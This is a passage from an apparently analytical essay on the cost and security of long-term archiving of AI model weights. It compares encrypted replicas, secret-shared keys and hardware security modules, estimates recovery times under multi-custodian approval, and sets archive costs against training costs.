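| Encrypted replicas | 10 | $60,000 |
| Encrypted fragments | 5 | $50,000 |
| Full shares | 5 | $50,000 |

Less protection would presumably make theft from each custodian more likely, but a split archive can tolerate that. If each custodian of an encrypted fragment had a 10% chance of being robbed per decade, compared with 1% for the single guarded vault, the chance of a thief getting the weights would be 0.86%. That is slightly lower than the vault's risk, at a tenth of the cost. The comparison fails if the custodians share a weakness, such as renting space in the same building, and cheap custodians may be more likely to share one.

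The assumptions may also overstate the cost of the single copy. A developer already guards the servers that run its current models, so one more locked cabinet in the same building may cost it almost nothing. An outside custodian of a readable replica would have to pay for its own guards. Most of these costs depend on the number of sites, not the number of models. The five vaults need the same guards whether they hold one model or fifty, so with fifty models, the $2.5 million a year for readable replicas comes to $50,000 per model.

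Special hardware for the key could easily cost more than the storage. In 2017 Jeff Barr announced that Amazon would rent out hardware security modules, the devices banks use to protect keys, for $1.45 per device per hour, or about $12,700 a year. That price is old, but Amazon still charges by the hour. At the 2017 price, five devices protecting five shares of a 32-byte key would cost $63,500 a year. That is about 500 times the lowest bill for storing ten terabytes of ciphertext.

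Renting all five devices from one company would also undo the separation between the key holders. Such devices make sense for a bank that uses its keys all day, but a weight archive may need its key once in ten years, so a card in a safe is probably enough, provided that no single holder can open the model.

### Getting the model back

The technical part of a recovery takes days. AWS takes 12 to 48 hours to retrieve a file from its slowest archive. Downloading two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes four and a half hours, and decrypting the file and checking its hash take about three hours each on an ordinary drive. AWS charges $180 to send the file. It also charges for retrieval and for a temporary copy in ordinary storage, which comes to about $11 for a week.

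The custodians' approval is likely to take much longer. Each may have to check who is asking, consult a lawyer and wait for a board to meet. Suppose a custodian takes 60 days on average, with widely varying times, and that each decides independently. If the waits follow the exponential distribution, a standard model for such delays, the first of five approvals arrives after 60/5 days on average, the second 60/4 days later and the third 60/3 days after that. The average wait for three approvals is therefore

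60/5 + 60/4 + 60/3 = 47 days

| Approvals needed | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The only custodian | 60 days |
| Any 1 of 5 | 12 days |
| Any 3 of 5 | 47 days |
| All 5 of 5 | 137 days |
| Any 4 of 7 | 46 days |

Spare custodians save time as well as protecting against loss, because nobody has to wait for the slowest ones before opening the archive. A 4-of-7 split is about as quick to open as a 3-of-5 split, even though it needs one more approval. With five readable replicas, the wait is short because any one custodian can release the model, but this lets the most easily persuaded custodian decide who gets it. Extra custodians don't shorten the wait if all of them are waiting for the same court to rule on who owns the model.

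Once the weights have been recovered, somebody has to run them on software that may be decades old. Altman and Landau treat outdated software much like a failed server. They suggest keeping several independent programs that can read a format and testing them regularly on sample files. They make the deliberately cautious assumption that half of these programs stop working after each major revision of the operating system, and Windows has had one about every six years.

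For a weight archive, the sample could be a small dummy model with the same architecture and file format. Staff could run it every year without asking anyone for a key share. If the architecture is secret, the developer or one trusted custodian would have to run the test. Opening the real archive for testing instead would create a readable copy each time.

### Compared with training a model

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and it based the hours partly on vague public statements by xAI. Storing ten terabytes for ten years at AWS's lowest price costs $1,200, or about 1/400,000 of the training cost. Even readable replicas with permanent guards at all five sites would cost $25 million over the decade, about 5% of the training cost if the vaults held only one model.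 Encrypted fragments would cost about 0.1% of the training cost.

The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends on a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly 10% of it on the final runs of models it released. The shares at two Chinese companies were 12% and 23%. A developer that lost a model wouldn't have to repeat all the experiments, because it would still know what it had learned from them. So the cost of the final run is a better guide than total research spending to the cost of a replacement, though the replacement would be a different model.

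Archiving is also getting cheaper relative to training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, finds that the cost of the most expensive single run has risen more slowly, roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Both figures rest on uncertain estimates, but at either rate storage and guards take up a shrinking share of the budget. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $2.5 million, the cost of a year of guards at five sites, in about half an hour.

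These comparisons show that a developer can afford any of the five arrangements. The $490 million cost of recreating an old model doesn't measure its worth, because nobody would pay that when an equally capable model is free to download. The model's value to historians, researchers and users attached to it is much harder to estimate, but that value doesn't need to be large to justify $50,000 a year shared among many models.

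### Costs that don't shrink with the archive

Smith and colleagues were thinking of archives of many exabytes when they called secret sharing impractical, and at that size it is too expensive. The table applies the lowest storage price and the $0.09 transfer price to one exabyte (a million terabytes) and to one model. An exabyte customer would negotiate discounts, but not enough to change this conclusion. The last row assumes, as before, that half of all custodians fail or leave within ten years.

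| Overhead with five custodians | One exabyte | One two-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra storage for full shares instead of encrypted fragments | $40 million a year | $80 a year |
| Renewing full shares once | $1.8 billion | $3,600 |
| Renewing only the key shares | Under one cent | Under one cent |
| Finding new custodians | One every three years | One every three years |

Extra storage and re-encryption cost very little, even for an archive of fifty models. Renewing full shares is affordable for one model but would cost $180,000 each time for fifty, which is another reason to split only the key.

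The work of coordinating custodians doesn't depend on the size of the files. Somebody must vet each custodian, agree a contract under the right country's law, check that the custodian still exists, and find a successor when it doesn't. With encrypted replicas, one of the ten custodians would need replacing about every 17 months. If vetting each successor takes six months, a search would be under way about a third of the time. Over a century, about 80 people or organisations would hold a ciphertext or a key share, twice as many as with encrypted fragments.

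Each time a key holder changes, at least three current holders must also take part in a share renewal. ICANN has kept finding volunteers for its ceremonies, but it may be harder to keep people interested in an archive that almost nobody uses.

Several developers could share one group of custodians, which would spread the cost of vetting and give the custodians enough work to stay in practice. But a single event that exposed enough custodians would expose every developer's archived models.
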